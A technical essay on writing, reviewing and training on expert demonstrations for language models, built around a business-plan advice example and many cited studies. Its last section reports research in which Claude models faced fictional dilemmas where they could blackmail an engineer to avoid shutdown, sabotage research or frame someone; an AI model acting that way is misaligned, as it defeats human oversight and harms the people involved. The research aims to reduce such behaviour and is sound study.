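The developer should then test the score by having the model write 64 replies to each of 50 new prompts. For each prompt, experts compare the highest-scoring reply with one chosen at random, without knowing which is which. If the scorer's choices were no better than random, they would win 32 or more of the 50 comparisons only about 3 per cent of the time, so fewer than 32 wins is a reason not to train. The comparison is worth repeating with the best of 4 and the best of 16 replies. If the experts' preference for the highest-scoring reply weakens as the number of replies grows, the highest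 scores are already going to the wrong replies.

A scorer can pass these tests and still fail later. Keeping the best of 64 replies shifts the distribution of replies by a KL divergence of only about 3.2, while an RL run can shift it much further, towards kinds of reply that the tests didn't include. Experts therefore need to keep comparing the current model's replies with those of earlier checkpoints during training. Ye and Benton used 100 expert grades for each of these comparisons. A score is good enough to train on as long as experts who can't see the score or the rubric keep preferring the replies of the model trained on it, and the model to keep is the last one they preferred.

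## Writing and reviewing expert demonstrations

If no scorer passes those tests, the developer needs demonstrations, and the advisers who rated replies to the meal-kit plan are the obvious people to write them. But even a good adviser may submit a reply that contains very little of what she knows if she has only four minutes, doesn't know who will read it, and has a chatbot open in another window. So the value of expert data depends heavily on how the developer commissions and checks it.

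### Drafting the guidelines

Writers need to know what the developer wants and which aim takes priority when two conflict. Detailed rules make a large team more consistent, but experts who follow a list of rules tend to demonstrate only what its author could put into words, which is also the weakness of a rubric. Rules work best for policy questions that an expert cannot guess, such as whether the assistant may tell a user not to sign a contract, while decisions about how to write a good response can be left to the expert.

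Experts can also show the developer which faults the guidelines should cover. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, asked eight trained creative writers to edit 25 model-written paragraphs each and name every fault in their own words. The writers made about 1,600 edits and used 50 different labels. The researchers merged these into seven categories, keeping only those that at least four writers had contributed to. When a larger group later made 8,035 edits using the seven categories, they chose "other" only ten times. A developer could likewise ask business advisers to edit the current model's replies and name the faults they find.

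A team needs to decide which aims take priority before anyone writes demonstrations. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the guidelines for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from demonstrations and then from human comparisons. In the final evaluation, contractors were to put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness, unless an output was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about something like loans or medicine. In borderline cases, they were to choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. But the same contractors had put helpfulness first when producing the training data. The researchers acknowledged this mismatch between the demonstrations and the evaluation and left it for later work.

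Vague instructions can add noise, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, warns that they can also introduce a systematic bias, which the model then learns. If the guidelines for business plans say only "be supportive", most writers will probably soften bad news, and averaging over writers will not remove the effect.

### Choosing prompts with a coverage grid

Real users' prompts show how people ask, including what they leave out, but they include few rare and serious cases. Experts can invent those cases, although invented prompts tend to be tidier than real ones. A grid shows how many of each the developer needs.

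| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Situation (12) | Wrong total; missing cost; price below cost; growth without evidence; market too small; competitor overlooked; legal duty overlooked; reliance on one customer; founder lacks a vital skill; too little information to judge; sound plan; sound plan that looks odd |
| Stakes (5) | Classroom exercise; hobby; some savings; a job given up; the family home as security |
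| User's attitude (3) | Asks for blunt criticism; asks neutrally; wants reassurance |

This grid has 12 × 5 × 3 = 180 cells, and five examples per cell make 900 demonstrations. That is a small set by most standards, but the RLHF Book, discussing the LIMA study of 2023, accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially. The five examples should come from different writers and concern different trades. With only one example, there would be no way to tell what the cell requires from what that writer happened to do.

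The developer can remove three impossible cells, because a classroom exercise has no real founder who could lack a skill. Other cells can merge if experts would write the same reply for them. To check this, the developer can take a reply from one cell and ask an adviser whether it would also work in the neighbouring one. When a plan contains too little information, a good reply asks for the missing figures whatever the stakes, so 15 cells become three. If classroom exercises and hobbies turn out to need the same replies in the ten other situations, merging them removes another 30 cells, leaving 135 cells and 675 demonstrations.

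Rarity alone is a poor reason to drop a cell. Few users may ask for reassurance about a plan that puts their home at risk, but a flattering reply does the most damage in that case. The grid also needs enough sound plans. In the reduced grid, 540 demonstrations report a flaw and only 120 tell the user that the plan is sound. Using the 225 saved demonstrations for sound plans would raise the 120 to 345 and give the model many more examples of not finding fault.

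A much smaller design covers every pair of values but not every combination of three. It assigns one attitude to each of the 60 pairings of situation and stakes, rotating the attitudes so that each also appears with every situation and every level of stakes. At five examples per cell, this takes 300 demonstrations. This design is a reasonable pilot, but it may leave out the founder who has made a tenfold error, has staked her home on it and wants to hear that all is well.

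### Selecting and testing the writers

A test for writers should resemble the work they will do. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) used online workers to write demonstrations for 1,000 general instructions, and mixed three check questions into each worker's 15 tasks. One was how many Rs there are in "strawberry", and another was what someone on $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes. Such questions catch careless people but don't distinguish a business adviser from a careful teenager. For the meal-kit work, candidates could reply to three plans, one sound, one with a wrong total and one with a missing cost, and experienced advisers could grade the replies without seeing the candidates' names.

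The choice of grader also matters. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 trained writers and several models imitate 50 acclaimed authors. Expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7 per cent of comparisons with prompted models, while lay judges consistently preferred the models' writing. A recruiter without literary training might therefore choose the applicants whose prose most resembles a chatbot's.

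A developer benefits from having each successful candidate write at least one reply unaided and under observation. This confirms that she can do the work and provides a sample of her own style to compare with her later submissions.

InstructGPT shows how far an influential project went in this direction. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates on four things:

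- whether they flagged the same sensitive text as the researchers;
- whether they ranked model outputs as the researchers did;
- how well they wrote replies to delicate prompts, on a scale of one to seven;
- for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The cut-offs were 75 per cent agreement for the flags and rankings and six out of seven for the writing, but the researchers did not apply them strictly and made the final choice by judgement. The screening favoured people who noticed harm and agreed with the researchers. The researchers did not screen for subject knowledge, and of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, seven had a master's degree and none had a doctorate. The people who wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations were not experts in most of the subjects.

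The training set for SFT had 12,725 prompts, of which 1,430 came from customers. Contractors wrote the other 11,295, because early users of GPT-3 seldom phrased their requests as instructions. These figures overstate the number of separate pieces of writing. A contractor often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers built several training prompts from it by choosing different examples each time. The demonstrations were also short, averaging 38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. Half of those for contractors' prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, roughly a dozen words. Many of the tasks, such as labelling the sentiment of a tweet, needed no more than that, but a set like this contains little evidence of how to do harder ones, such as telling someone that her business will fail.

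### Writing from scratch or correcting a draft

Experts need a good brief to write a demonstration from scratch. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitated well-known authors. Each writer received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's voice and a specification of the content, which five doctoral students in English literature had helped prepare. The writers had no time limit. A similar brief for business advice would include a few admired replies, a description of the tone and the facts of the case.

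Experts have sometimes written good examples already. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned models on authors' complete works, expert judges preferred the models' imitations to those of trained writers in 62 per cent of comparisons. An author's own books were apparently a better source for that author's style than commissioned imitations. With consent, an adviser's old letters to clients could be used in the same way. Each letter would need a prompt, which a model can write by inferring a request that the letter would answer, as Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu did with published paragraphs.

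Correcting a model's draft is faster than writing a reply from scratch. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' editing study, a batch of 25 paragraphs took about three hours, or about seven minutes for each paragraph of some 200 words. At that rate, 900 corrections would take 108 hours. Writing 900 replies from scratch would take 600 hours if each took 40 minutes.

The study is also the best record of what experts change. Its 18 writers edited 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The prompts included instructions to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

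| Fault | Share of edits | Example of a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice or phrasing | 28% | "seemed to amplify" becomes "amplified" |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% | One long sentence about a drunken friend becomes several short ones |
| Unnecessary exposition | 18% | A road, no longer "a concrete behemoth", just casts a long shadow |
| Cliché | 17% | A realisation that settled "like a heavy blanket" becomes a plain statement that she was alone |
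| Purple prose | 17% for the last three together | A passage about "unspoken expectations" ends as "She cried without relief" |
| Lack of specificity and detail | | A doctor's vague "fall from grace" gives way to the ailments he treats |
| Inconsistent tense | | "began to drift" becomes "drifted down" |

The three models had nearly the same mix of faults. Newer models will have different faults, so the method is more useful today than the percentages.

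The corrections clearly helped. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of 200 paragraphs: the unedited draft, one edited by the model and one edited by a writer. Three people judged each set, and nobody judged a paragraph they had edited. They ranked the writer-edited version first 65 per cent of the time and the unedited one last 60 per cent of the time, with the model-edited version in between. But the ranking included no paragraphs that a person had written from scratch, so it can't show how much of the draft's weakness remained after editing. Of all the edits, 74 per cent replaced a phrase, 18 per cent deleted something and only 8 per cent added much. An editor who works this way has mostly accepted the draft's decisions about what to say and in what order. The researchers note that editing single paragraphs can miss structural faults, and that repetitive editing may tire people.

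*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's style remains after people edit its drafts. The 81 participants wrote some personal texts alone, such as wedding vows or an apology, and for others edited a model's draft until it sounded like them. According to a program that compares writing styles, editing moved the drafts towards the participants' own style. But the edited texts were still closer to the model's writing than to the participants' unaided writing, and they resembled other people's edited drafts more than their own editor's unaided work. Participants still often thought that the edited texts represented them. A practised editor might remove more of the model's style than these participants, who were not professional writers, but a reviewer's feeling that a reply now sounds right is weak evidence that the model's style is gone.

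Asking a model to polish an expert's text has a similar effect. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) used 86 essays from 2021, with experts' comments and the writers' revisions. When language models revised the same essays in response to the comments, the results were far from both the first drafts and the human revisions, and all the models shifted the essays in the same direction.

Experts therefore have the most reason to write from scratch when the model's usual manner is the problem, as with flattery or literary prose. When the difficulty lies in getting the facts right, correcting the model's draft may work just as well. As a compromise that takes little extra effort, the expert can note what the reply must say, and in what order, before she opens the draft.

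### The meal-kit reply, from guideline to final version

Suppose the guidelines say that a reply must state any mistake that would change the user's decision, give the correct figure, praise only what the writer would praise to a colleague, and show no contempt. The prompt comes from the cell for a wrong total, a job given up and a wish for reassurance. The founder attaches her plan, in which rent and wages come to £310,000 a year, mentions that she is signing the lease on Friday, and asks whether it all looks good. A model produces this draft:

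> Thank you for sharing such an exciting plan! The branding is distinctive and you clearly understand your customers. One thing to double-check is the revenue projection, which may be slightly optimistic: 400 subscribers at £50 a month comes to £240,000 a year rather than £2.4 million. You may want to revisit your cost assumptions accordingly. With a few refinements, you'll be in a great position to launch!

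The first adviser corrects the reply in three minutes. She changes "slightly optimistic" to "ten times too high" and deletes both exclamation marks. Every sentence except perhaps the last is now defensible, and the reply satisfies most of the guidelines.

A second adviser, who has written down what he would say before reading the corrected draft, has four objections. The founder has to read two compliments before she learns that the plan doesn't work. The reply never compares the true revenue with the rent and wages, although that comparison is the bad news. It ignores the lease, which is the only thing she can't easily undo. And the last sentence promises a successful launch after "a few refinements", which nobody who had done the sum would believe. Another round of small edits would not fix this, so he asks the first adviser to start again from his notes:

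> I wouldn't sign the lease on Friday. The revenue figure has an extra zero: 400 subscribers at £50 a month is £240,000 a year, and the plan has £2.4 million. Rent and wages alone are £310,000, so you would lose at least £70,000 in the first year before buying any food. It's an easy slip, and nothing is signed yet. Do you know how much of each £50 you keep after ingredients and delivery? If it were £20, you would need about 1,300 subscribers to cover rent and wages. With the real figure, we can see whether smaller premises or a higher price would be enough, though they may not be.

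In an earlier version of the second paragraph, she had stated the £20 as a fact. The second adviser pointed out that the plan did not include that figure, so she reworded it as a supposition.

### Reviewing, settling disagreements and revising the guidelines

The second adviser was useful because he had formed a view before he saw the draft. A reviewer who starts from the draft tends to correct its sentences, as the first adviser did. Reviewers should also not know who wrote a reply, since few people like to send back a senior colleague's work.

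Using a model as the reviewer would be cheaper. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, 2025) tested general models on 4,729 judgements of writing quality, most of them by experts, and found that the models did little better than chance. One model preferred a machine's paragraph to a passage by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. A reward model they trained on experts' edits chose correctly 74 per cent of the time. Stronger general models have appeared since, and a developer should test them on her own experts' judgements before using them as reviewers.

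Experts agree more on which passages are faulty than on what is wrong with them. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs in the 2024 study, their overlap on faulty passages was 0.57 on a scale from zero to one, and it fell to 0.23 when the category of fault also had to match. Two of them marked the same simile about "an unsolvable riddle", one as a cliché and the other as unnecessary exposition. Both wanted the phrase removed, so arguing over the category would have wasted their time.

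If two advisers disagree about a fact, someone can check it. If they disagree about policy, such as whether to begin with praise when the founder is anxious, the owner of the guidelines should decide and write the decision down. If both versions are good and differ only in manner, the developer can keep both, because Chakrabarty and colleagues found that variety among editors protected the texts from sounding alike. A merged version that offends neither adviser is usually the worst choice, because it loses whatever made each reply good.

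Screening contractors does not guarantee that they will agree with one another. InstructGPT's screened contractors agreed on 72.6 per cent of comparisons, while a separate, unscreened group agreed on 77.3 per cent. Agreement of 70 to 80 per cent may be normal for such a broad set of tasks.

The meal-kit case showed that the guidelines did not cover commitments the user is about to make. After adding a rule, the developer must recheck earlier replies, or the training set will contain both the old behaviour and the new. Marking each demonstration with the version of the guidelines its writer used makes these replies easy to find. OpenAI also revised its instructions during the InstructGPT project, and its researchers answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room. This helps because writers are usually the first to notice a gap. A pilot of 50 demonstrations will expose many gaps while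 there is still little to redo.

The developer should decide which prompts to hold back for testing before the writing starts. InstructGPT's researchers split customers' prompts by user, so that nobody's requests appeared in both the training and the test data. For the grid, the developer should hold back whole business plans. If the meal-kit plan appears three times with different attitudes, all three prompts should go in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the model can pass the test by remembering that this plan has an extra zero. Examples in the guidelines should come only from the training data.

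### How curated data stop being expert data

Soon after chatbots became available, crowdworkers began using them for writing tasks. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023) estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33 to 46 per cent of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had used a language model to summarise abstracts. A month later, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) found a rate of about a third on Prolific, a platform for research participants. Summarising is an easy task to hand to a chatbot, so these rates may not apply to experts.

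In a second experiment with 720 workers, directly asking them not to use chatbots and showing them the source text as an image together reduced estimated chatbot use from 27.6 to 15.9 per cent. Asking them to use their own words had no significant effect. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a chatbot was unreliable. Strict checks, such as whether someone had finished impossibly fast, identified 31 workers as users, but only 11 of them admitted it.

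The summaries that the classifier attributed to models were better at keeping essential keywords (40.1 per cent, compared with 31.2 per cent for the others), but they were also much more alike, with a homogeneity score of 45.6 per cent against 27.1. Contaminated data may therefore pass a quality check on each item, and the fault appears only when someone compares many items. Warning signs include different writers using the same openings and phrases, and submissions that are closer to the model's own reply than to the sample the writer produced under observation. These comparisons can't settle every case. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that measures such as vocabulary range separated model-written from human text across eight models and five kinds of writing, but were much worse at separating unedited human text from human text that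 a model had edited.

The 2026 reporting on expert platforms describes cases of workers using AI to do their tasks but gives no rates. A spokeswoman for Mercor, which hires professionals to produce and grade training data, told the Wall Street Journal, in a report that Mint carried in January, that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature based on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes a retail expert whose job was to write requests that would make a model fail. The time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the software that monitored her, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her request harder, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. According to the feature, all the data companies forbid this.

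Haste also damages work that people do by themselves. In the data, replies get shorter from one batch to the next, specific details disappear, and writers miss errors in the users' figures. Time logs may hide the cause. Another Mercor worker told 凤凰网 that he read instructions with the tracker off and finished slow tasks unpaid, for fear of losing his place. His logs would make the time limit look generous to a manager.

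Writers on the same project can also come to follow different standards. A communications expert who spoke to bianet under a pseudonym described a client that cut the time per task and tripled the workforce, while the grading criteria kept changing and team leaders seldom answered questions. This is only one person's account, but under such conditions each group of writers will develop its own style. A sign of this is that a simple classifier can tell from a reply who wrote it or in which month. The differences do the most harm when style varies with subject. If one brusque adviser writes all the replies about family homes, the model may learn to be brusque when the stakes are high, so each writer should work across the whole grid.

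Reviewers who approve by default are harder to spot, because their work looks like a series of successes. Their approval rates approach 100 per cent, they spend less time on each review than reading would take, and they make few changes, all small. The writers in the editing study made 2.4 edits on average even to model paragraphs that they rated ten out of ten. The most reliable check is to plant faulty replies among the real ones. A reviewer who approves 16 of 40 planted replies misses about 40 per cent of faults, give or take 15 points. At that rate, if 135 of 900 drafts had a serious fault, about 54 would get past the reviewer into the training set. A second reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce that to about 22 if the two reviewers' misses were unrelated, but both are likely to miss a wrong figure in the middle of a fluent, courteous reply.

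## What a model learns from demonstrations

SFT copies whatever the text contains, so the model learns a wrong figure that two reviewers missed in the same way as it learns everything the adviser did well. The case for demonstrations relies on that same property. The argument is that experts can produce the behaviour even when they can't define it, and that each response they write shows many good qualities at once, including some that nobody has named. SFT then passes those qualities on to the model, and a fixed text, unlike a score, gives the model nothing to exploit. If all of this is true, a developer can specify candour without defining it, and demonstrations are the cleanest way to specify behaviour that scores capture badly.

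### How much information a response carries

Information theory gives a rough measure of how much a model can learn from one response. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so less likely events carry more. A choice between two replies carries at most one bit on average, and only when both choices were equally likely beforehand. If raters prefer the frank reply nine times in ten, the average falls to 0.47 bits. A grade from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits.

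A written response carries information at every token:

$$I(y^*\mid x) \;=\; -\sum_t \log_2 \pi_\theta\big(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t}\big)$$

Apart from the sign and the base of the logarithm, this is the SFT objective for a single response, so training reduces the number of bits needed to encode the expert's text using the model's probabilities. The average number of bits per token depends on the model and the text, but if it is one, for illustration, a 500-token response carries about 500 bits. An adviser who spends 40 minutes on such a response then supplies 12.5 bits a minute, while one who compares two replies in two minutes supplies at most half a bit a minute.

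This count measures surprise rather than usefulness. Five hundred random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carry about 8,300 bits and teach nothing. A good reply is far more useful, but much of what makes it surprising is still incidental. In her final reply to the meal-kit plan, the adviser starts with the lease, writes that the revenue figure has "an extra zero", and uses contractions. She would insist on starting with the lease, but she could just as well have written "ten times too high", and the text doesn't show which of these choices she would defend.

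*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) offers a hypothesis about why SFT does worse than RL when training can change only a few of a model's parameters. RL supplies little information: if the model writes k replies to a prompt and each one passes or fails, the rewards carry at most k bits. But only the features that earn reward correlate with it, which separates the signal from the noise. SFT has no reward to correlate with, so it must treat every token as equally informative and store irrelevant detail along with the useful structure. RL's advantage is less certain for hard-to-score behaviour, because the scorer's standard determines what counts as signal, and a judge that favours flattery gives a very clean signal for flattery.

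A set of demonstrations can partly separate essential features from optional ones, because SFT reproduces how often each feature appears. Suppose all five writers in a cell of the grid start with the decision that the founder faces, and two of the five use contractions. A model that fits their replies well will nearly always start with the decision and will use contractions about 40 per cent of the time. But if the writers share an incidental habit, for instance because they all corrected drafts by the same model, the trained model will learn that habit as firmly as it learns their candour.

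Researchers have also tried to find the important tokens automatically. *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the initial model to estimate how much task-specific information each token carries, and weights the SFT objective accordingly. This weighting may reduce the influence of filler, but a task-specific phrase can still be incidental, as "an extra zero" is. Some adversarial methods instead learn which features distinguish expert text from the model's own.

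Counting tokens also ignores repetition. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes this point about training a student model on responses it writes itself, with a teacher model supplying a training signal at every token. Two positions in a text can change the student's parameters in nearly the same way, so the number of tokens can greatly overstate how much there is to learn. The same presumably applies to expert replies. After 49 replies that start with the decision, a fiftieth that does the same adds little on that point, even if its wording is new and carries hundreds of bits.

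So a model could learn at most 500 bits about good advice from the reply, and nobody knows how many of those bits are useful. The only way to find out whether it learns the qualities that matter is to train it and ask experts to read what it writes.

### Models trained on one author's books

The best evidence that they do get through comes from a study of literary style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They had 28 trained writers and several models imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Ernest Hemingway and Han Kang, in excerpts of up to 450 words. In the first part, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the same brief as the writers.

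For the second part, the researchers chose 30 living authors from the list and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each one's complete works. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each. Each training prompt gave one of these descriptions and asked for a passage in the author's style, and the response was the author's original passage. The researchers left the original passages later used in the test out of the training data and checked that the models did not reproduce text from the books.

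The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared a human excerpt with a model's, without knowing which was which. They chose which excerpt was better written and which was closer to the author's style. When judging style, they also saw the author's original. No writer judged her own work. The two groups made 10,920 judgements in total. Odds ratios above one favour the models, and 95 per cent confidence intervals are in brackets.

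| Readers and question | Prompted models | GPT-4o fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closeness to style | 0.16 (0.08–0.29) | 8.16 (4.69–14.2) |
| Experts, quality of writing | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | 1.87 (1.16–3.02) |
| General readers, closeness to style | 1.06 (0.90–1.25) | 16.65 (13.03–21.28) |
| General readers, quality of writing | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) | 5.42 (4.41–6.66) |

Each of these ratios divides the odds that readers picked the model's excerpt by the odds that they picked the human one. With only two excerpts to choose from, the second number is the inverse of the first, so the ratio is the square of the odds of picking the model's excerpt. A ratio of 8.16 therefore means that experts picked the fine-tuned model about 74 per cent of the time, and 1.87 means about 58 per cent, with an interval of roughly 52 to 63 per cent. The experts reversed their verdict on both questions,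 but their preference for the model on writing quality was modest.

The prompted models received a description of the style by people who had studied it, along with 20 examples, but their writing did not satisfy the experts. The prompts for fine-tuning named the author and the content without describing the style, yet the resulting models came much closer to it. The fine-tuned models also lost habits that nobody had told them to drop. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts and only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. The density of clichés statistically explained 16.4 per cent of the link between a high Pangram score and the experts' dislike of an excerpt before fine-tuning, and 1.3 per cent afterwards, which is indistinguishable from zero.

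This is good evidence that SFT can teach a model qualities nobody has listed, but the two parts of the study differ in more than the method. The fine-tuned models had seen complete works instead of 20 excerpts, they were all copies of GPT-4o, and they imitated only the 30 living authors. Some of the improvement may come from having more examples.

The size of the training corpus had almost no relation to the gain from fine-tuning, with a correlation below 0.1 for both questions. This offers limited reassurance to someone planning to commission a few hundred replies, because even the smallest corpus was probably much larger. The reported costs of $25 to $276 per author include $3 for generating text and otherwise assume $25 per million tokens of training. If the researchers paid for each token once, the corpora ranged from about 0.9 million to 11 million tokens. The reduced grid of 675 business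 replies, at 200 tokens each, comes to 135,000 tokens, less than a sixth of the smallest corpus. The analysis by author also pools all the readers, and 21 of the 24 who judged each pair were general readers, so it mostly reflects lay taste.

The study's results are mixed on whether experts can produce the behaviour. Expert readers strongly preferred the trained writers' work to the prompted models', but general readers saw no clear difference in style and thought the models wrote better. Even though the writers had as much time as they wanted, both groups of readers preferred, on average, the work of models that had learned from the authors themselves.

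Chakrabarty and Dhillon examined the reasons readers gave in a companion paper with the same task, the same number of expert writers and 131 lay judges. The two papers overlap too much to count as independent confirmation. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. Experts discussed narrative voice, the inner life of characters, imagery and syntax, and how these served the meaning. So experts can name a good deal of what they value when they are looking at a particular passage. In the first study, experts also agreed with one another far more than general readers did, with agreement of 0.41 to 0.67 compared with 0.08 to 0.26, on a scale where zero is chance and one is perfect agreement.

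Chakrabarty and Dhillon also interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them they had preferred text by a model. Some began to question the criteria they had just used, and many said they could no longer confidently tell good machine writing from human writing. Experts may therefore judge a text differently if they know where it came from, which is a practical reason to hide the source from them.

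Several things limit how far the result applies to other behaviour. The training data were published books, which an author and an editor may have spent years on, rather than examples commissioned at a fixed rate. A 450-word excerpt gives no evidence about structure over a chapter. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may need less help or have different faults. Most importantly for business advice, the brief already specified the content, so the writers and models only had to decide how to say it. An adviser with the meal-kit plan also has to decide what to say, and choosing to start with the lease matters more than how she phrases it.

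GPT-4o's original training data probably also included a great deal of writing by and about these authors. Fine-tuning may have taught the model the style, or may only have selected a style it could already produce.

### Whether demonstrations teach more than style

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case that demonstrations mostly select among behaviours a model has already learned in pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts were varied, but the responses all had the tone of a helpful assistant. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged the resulting model, also called LIMA, as good as or better than GPT-4 in 43 per cent of cases, and as good as or better than DaVinci003,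 an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65 per cent. LIMA also generally beat the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

From this, Zhou and colleagues argued for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and ability in its original training, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format and style to use with people. Further tests with a smaller model were consistent with this, as more varied prompts and better answers both helped, while more examples of the same kind did not.

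If the hypothesis is right, a few hundred demonstrations should be enough for any behaviour the model can already produce, and no number will be enough for one it can't. It therefore matters whether the model can already produce candour or research judgement. The evidence from LIMA can't settle that, partly because its tests measured readers' preferences. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a specific task, such as school mathematics. The task-specific models did far better at the tasks. But when GPT-4o judged answers to the mathematics questions using the LIMA study's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA-style answers, even though many of them were wrong.

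Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They tried to turn the original Llama 2 into its chat version by changing only the last layer, which converts the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. They left the layers that relate words to one another unchanged, and reasoned that any improvement made this way was a change in style. The modified model gained all of the chat version's improvement on tests of toxic and unsafe output, an average of 78 per cent of its improvement in truthfulness and 58 per cent in mathematics.

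One of their examples shows what was missing. Asked for the total cost of some pastries, the original model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. The restyled model set out the calculation line by line, as the chat version did, and got every line right. But it then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894, while the chat version got the correct total of $694. A model trained on an adviser's replies to business plans could similarly learn the adviser's order and tone but still get the total wrong. Demonstrations of candour are a poor way to teach the arithmetic a model needs to reach a correct assessment, which it could then give candidly.

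Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, disagree with that way of drawing the line. They see no reason why superficial knowledge should be limited to what a change in the last layer can bring out. They propose to measure instead how much information someone has to add to a model before it can do a task:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \;=\; \min_{P}\big\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\big\}$$

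The complexity of a task T is the length in bits of the shortest computer program P_θ that reaches the required level of performance δ, where P_θ can use the model's parameters θ. A program might consist of a prompt, a set of training examples or a change to the parameters, and its length includes whichever of these it uses, in compressed form. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so any program that works gives only an upper limit on the complexity.

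For some tasks the upper limits are very low. After the first stage of its original training, Olmo3-32B reached 72.2 per cent on school mathematics problems with a program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as nine expert replies at the illustrative 500 bits each. Before that, none of the three models in the study had scored above 29.6 per cent. A program of 151 kilobytes, over 270 times as long, raised Olmo3-32B's score only to 78.4 per cent, and the researchers could not do much better with longer ones. They therefore accept the critics' observation that a few examples don't bring a model to its best performance, but they think the hypothesis still holds, because it requires only that a little information gets a model a long way.

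The measure requires a way to score each answer. The three tasks in the experiments were all scored automatically: mathematics, English-to-French translation, and following instructions that a program can check. Nobody yet knows how many bits of demonstration are needed for candour, and experts would have to judge each program's output to measure it.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises studies in which SFT mainly changed the probabilities of stylistic words, while attempts to add new facts at this stage made models more likely to invent things. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than style. On this evidence, literary voice and the tone of bad news are good candidates for demonstrations. It is less clear whether demonstrations can teach a model to give the bad news at all. A model that can find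 the error and tends to bury it may need only a change of habit, but judging which of ten flaws in a research plan would ruin the experiment is closer to an ability.

### Demonstrations that state their reasons

A habit learned from examples may not extend to new situations. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, met this problem when it tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model with a goal can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe what worked. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 did something seriously wrong in three such dilemmas, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

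The researchers began with bare demonstrations. Claude generated thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, and a judge model kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had not taken the unethical option. Training on these reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. The researchers then generated new responses under an additional instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and removed the instruction before training. These responses also avoided the unethical option, but they were more likely to discuss the ethics and explain the choice. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

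| Data for further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Correct behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the response | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The judge checked whether the assistant had taken the unethical option, and by that criterion responses with and without reasoning were equally good. Yet including the reasoning had a large effect on what the model learned. This supports the claim that a response can teach a model more than a scorer checks for, and shows that correct behaviour alone may teach it little.

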